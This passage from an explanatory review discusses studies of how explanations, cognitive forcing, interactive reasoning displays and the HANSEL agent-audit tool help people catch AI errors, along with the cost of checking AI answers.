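The comparison with written directions is the best evidence that the effort of checking matters. The directions ("left, up, right" and so on) described the whole route, as the drawn line did, but people had to trace them through the maze step by step. In an exploratory analysis, people with written directions accepted wrong answers about as often as people with no explanation. One weakness is that Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited the written-directions group separately and compared it with people from their first experiment, instead of randomly assigning people to explanations.

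The claim that explanations help more as the task gets harder has less support. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted no difference in small mazes and count the prediction as confirmed. But the interval for small mazes is so wide that the drawn route could have cut the odds of a missed error almost ninefold or raised them fivefold. They report no direct test of whether the benefit was larger in large mazes than in small ones, and the intervals for the two sizes overlap heavily.

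Their fifth experiment measured how many credits people would give up for an explanation. People chose repeatedly between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer credits. The lower offer rose or fell after each choice until it approached the amount at which the person would accept either option. People gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn route in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for written directions. They seem to value an explanation more when it saves them more work.

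In a small exploratory experiment, the drawn route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. But a program that can turn the line blue already has the information it needs to withdraw the answer. Even if the line didn't change colour, a short program could check whether it crossed a wall. Explanations are more useful when a person can make a check that the system can't, such as recognising that the object the network labelled a carrot is an orange.

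Explanations may also help more with mazes than with ordinary tasks. Before the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran two others in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages, with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. The effects didn't look large, so they stopped early and did not report the numbers. They suspect the task was a poor test of their predictions, but it is much closer to ordinary use than a maze. It also resembles one of Fok and Weld's main examples of a checkable explanation, a highlighted sentence stating that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm.

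### Making people think first

Designers can also use cognitive forcing to make people think before they accept an answer. Romeo and Conti's review includes one study of it, *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which showed participants photographs of meals. Participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about 10. A simulated AI suggested both and was right about the highest-carbohydrate ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

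Some designs showed the suggestion and its explanation at once, and some of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. Others, called forcing designs, made participants ask for the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it or answer first. The analysis covered 199 crowd workers, who each tried two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each. The table gives the results for participants' first choice, which ingredient to remove, and their ratings of the designs.

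| | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | Does not apply | 64% | 48% |
| "The system was complex", out of 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| Trust, out of 5 | Does not apply | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use it often, out of 5 | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

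Forcing reduced missed errors by 16 percentage points but hardly changed overall accuracy. Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, we can infer from the averages that people were correct on about 72 per cent of its right suggestions when they saw the explanation immediately, and about 67 per cent with forcing. With forcing, people caught more of the AI's errors but followed fewer of its right suggestions, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. A designer who cares mainly about missed errors might still prefer forcing.

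People without the AI did far better than either of the other groups on the questions it got wrong. In those questions, the AI failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one. Participants could have noticed that the bread or rice on the plate was missing from the AI's list of ingredients, but they had to think to compare the two.

The forcing designs lowered user ratings less than some accounts suggest. Participants found them significantly more complex, but the differences in trust and willingness to use them were not significant. Participants who trusted or liked the AI more did worse when its suggestions were wrong.

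Everyone who used the AI in this experiment had access to an explanation, so the results show the effect of forcing, not of explanations. The 30-second wait also adds six minutes to 12 questions, whether or not the AI is wrong.

### Following a language model's reasoning

A language model can write a plausible argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one, but readers can guard against this if they are able to check each step themselves.

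A math problem might ask for the area of a bathroom floor that is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, with six-inch tiles. A model might write that the floor is 60 inches wide, convert that to six feet, and get the wrong area. A reader who knows that 60 inches is five feet can catch the mistake without knowing anything about the model. If every step follows from the problem, the answer is right even if the model reached it another way.

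*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the layout of an LLM's step-by-step solutions affects how well people check them. Each of 125 university students reviewed 10 solutions to school mathematics problems, nine of them wrong. With no time limit, the students judged whether each solution was right and, if not, named the faulty step.

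One group saw the solution as ordinary text. The other three groups saw the problem and a summary of its facts beside the solution, with a colour for each quantity and buttons for moving through the steps. Depending on the group, the steps appeared as highlighted text, lines of simple computer code or a diagram with arrows linking the quantities. The incorrect solutions came from an existing collection of planted errors, and the researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025, to prepare the displays.

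| Display | Right or wrong judged correctly | Faulty step found | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive displays did significantly better than ordinary text on both measures of accuracy, although the result for interactive text was close to the threshold. None of them was significantly faster. (The paper prints the same overall test result, H = 13.12, for judgements, faulty steps and time. At least two of these are probably copying errors, but the separate comparisons between displays have different statistics.)

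Nine in every 10 solutions were wrong, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90 per cent, better than any group's average. The first column alone is therefore weak evidence of whether students could tell right solutions from wrong ones. The second column is better evidence, because a student who called everything wrong would still have had to find the faulty one of four to seven steps.

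The averages show that students missed fewer errors with the diagram than with ordinary text. Each student saw nine wrong solutions and one right one. Students with the diagram made about 1.44 mistakes each, so they missed at most 16 per cent of the wrong solutions. Students with ordinary text made about 2.65 mistakes each, and at most one of those could be a rejection of the right solution, so they missed at least 18 per cent. The same calculation can't show whether the other two displays reduced missed errors.

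The study provides much weaker evidence on wrongful rejections, since each group reviewed only about 30 correct solutions in total. It also had no group that saw only the final answer. University students can solve school mathematics problems themselves, and might have caught just as many errors that way. The study does show that layout can make the same reasoning easier or harder to check. However, each interactive display combined several features, so it is unclear whether the summary, the colours or the step buttons helped most.

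### Checking an agent's work afterwards

An agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, for example by searching websites and applying filters. Its answer may be a single line, such as the address of the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but checking it can mean retracing a dozen steps. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) built a tool to shorten this work.

HANSEL uses a language model, GPT-5.4, to find the pages that supported an agent's answer in the record of what the agent did. It reopens those pages live, with the agent's searches and filters restored, and highlights the relevant parts in red. In one case, an agent had searched in Highland Park instead of Detroit. A user who notices this can correct the location on the same page and keep the other filters.

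Zhang and colleagues compared HANSEL with a more ordinary display that gave the agent's answer and links to its sources. Both displays included the full record of the agent's steps. Fourteen participants each checked eight answers, four with each display, and could correct any they thought were wrong. Half the answers were wrong. The answers came from agents running on the 2025 models o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, which had completed only about 40 per cent of the tasks in the original tests.

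| | Ordinary display | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct when the agent was right | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Final answer correct when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Average time, correct final answers | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

As in the query experiment, HANSEL's clearest benefit was in time. The saving was significant, and it was nearly the same when the researchers included incorrect final answers. The difference in accuracy was not significant, but the study was far too small to establish whether accuracy differed. With 28 wrong answers for each display, it had 80 per cent power only for a difference of roughly 36 percentage points.

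Participants felt much surer with HANSEL, which is a concern because they still failed to reach the right answer in nine of the 28 cases where the agent was wrong. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some participants checked only whether the agent had taken the expected kinds of action, such as sorting by price, and not whether it had done so correctly. Participants were also watched by a researcher and told to submit correct answers, so they may have checked more carefully than they would at home.

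### What the evidence leaves out

When a system chooses the evidence, it can leave out whatever would show that the answer is wrong. Human annotators marked 211 pages as necessary for tracing or checking the agents' answers across 96 tasks. HANSEL found 86.3 per cent of them and left out about 29. Some of the passages it selected did not appear on the page, because the language model had output its own reasoning as if it were the page's content.

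Better extraction would solve only part of this problem. Zhang and colleagues designed HANSEL to show how the agent reached its answer, so they told the language model to discard plans the agent had abandoned. Even a perfect selection of the agent's evidence would omit the cheaper apartment if the agent left a second website without seeing the apartment there. HANSEL can still warn the user when an agent answers from memory without visiting any relevant page, because the display is then empty.

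The claim that an apartment is the "cheapest" is hard to check because no single page can show that no cheaper one exists. The cooking system's "no" answers and the kitchen policies posed the same problem.

The drawn routes in the mazes had a milder form of this weakness. A route that goes through a wall is wrong, but another route might lead to the same exit. Fok and Weld call this one-sided verification. Someone who finds a flaw in an explanation has learned that it doesn't support the answer, but the answer may still be right. They can either reject the answer and risk rejecting a correct one, or solve the problem themselves, in which case the explanation has saved them no time.

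A display could help people check negative answers by showing what the system searched as well as what it found. For example, if the system found no carrot in a video, it could show a still picture from every five seconds. A two-minute video would need 24 pictures, which viewers could scan much faster than they could watch the video. Fok and Weld describe a related idea, in which the system presents evidence for and against several possible answers without recommending one. This would force people to compare the options, but the system would still choose the evidence.

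### When checking costs too much

Even a reliable check may not be worth making. Suppose a system is right with probability *p*, a right answer is worth *B* more than a wrong one, and a check costs *C* and always leads to the right answer. Checking pays only if

(1 − *p*)*B* > *C*

In the maze experiments with bonuses, the AI was right 80 per cent of the time, so a perfect check raised the expected bonus by a fifth of the full amount, or 10 cents for the 50-cent bonus and 0.2 cents for the 1-cent bonus. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid participants in most of their experiments $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. At that rate, the larger bonus justified about 30 seconds of checking and the smaller one less than a second. People who accepted wrong answers when the bonus was 1 cent may have had better uses for their time.

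If the AI had been right 98 per cent of the time, even the larger bonus would have justified only three seconds. Fok and Weld make a similar point with the example of a person who is right 60 per cent of the time and an AI that is right 99.999 per cent of the time. They argue that if the person is unsure, following the AI is sensible even when its answer turns out to be wrong, though the usual definition would count that as overreliance.

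As systems improve, people have to check more answers to catch each error. Participants in the HANSEL study took about 130 seconds to check an answer, and half the answers were wrong, so a person who caught every error would find one for every four minutes or so of checking. If the agent were right 98 per cent of the time, the same person would need an average of 50 checks to find one error, which would take about 109 minutes. With the ordinary display, at 168 seconds a check, it would take about 140 minutes. Few people would spend that long to avoid a small mistake, such as renting the second-cheapest apartment, but a company whose agents send payments might.
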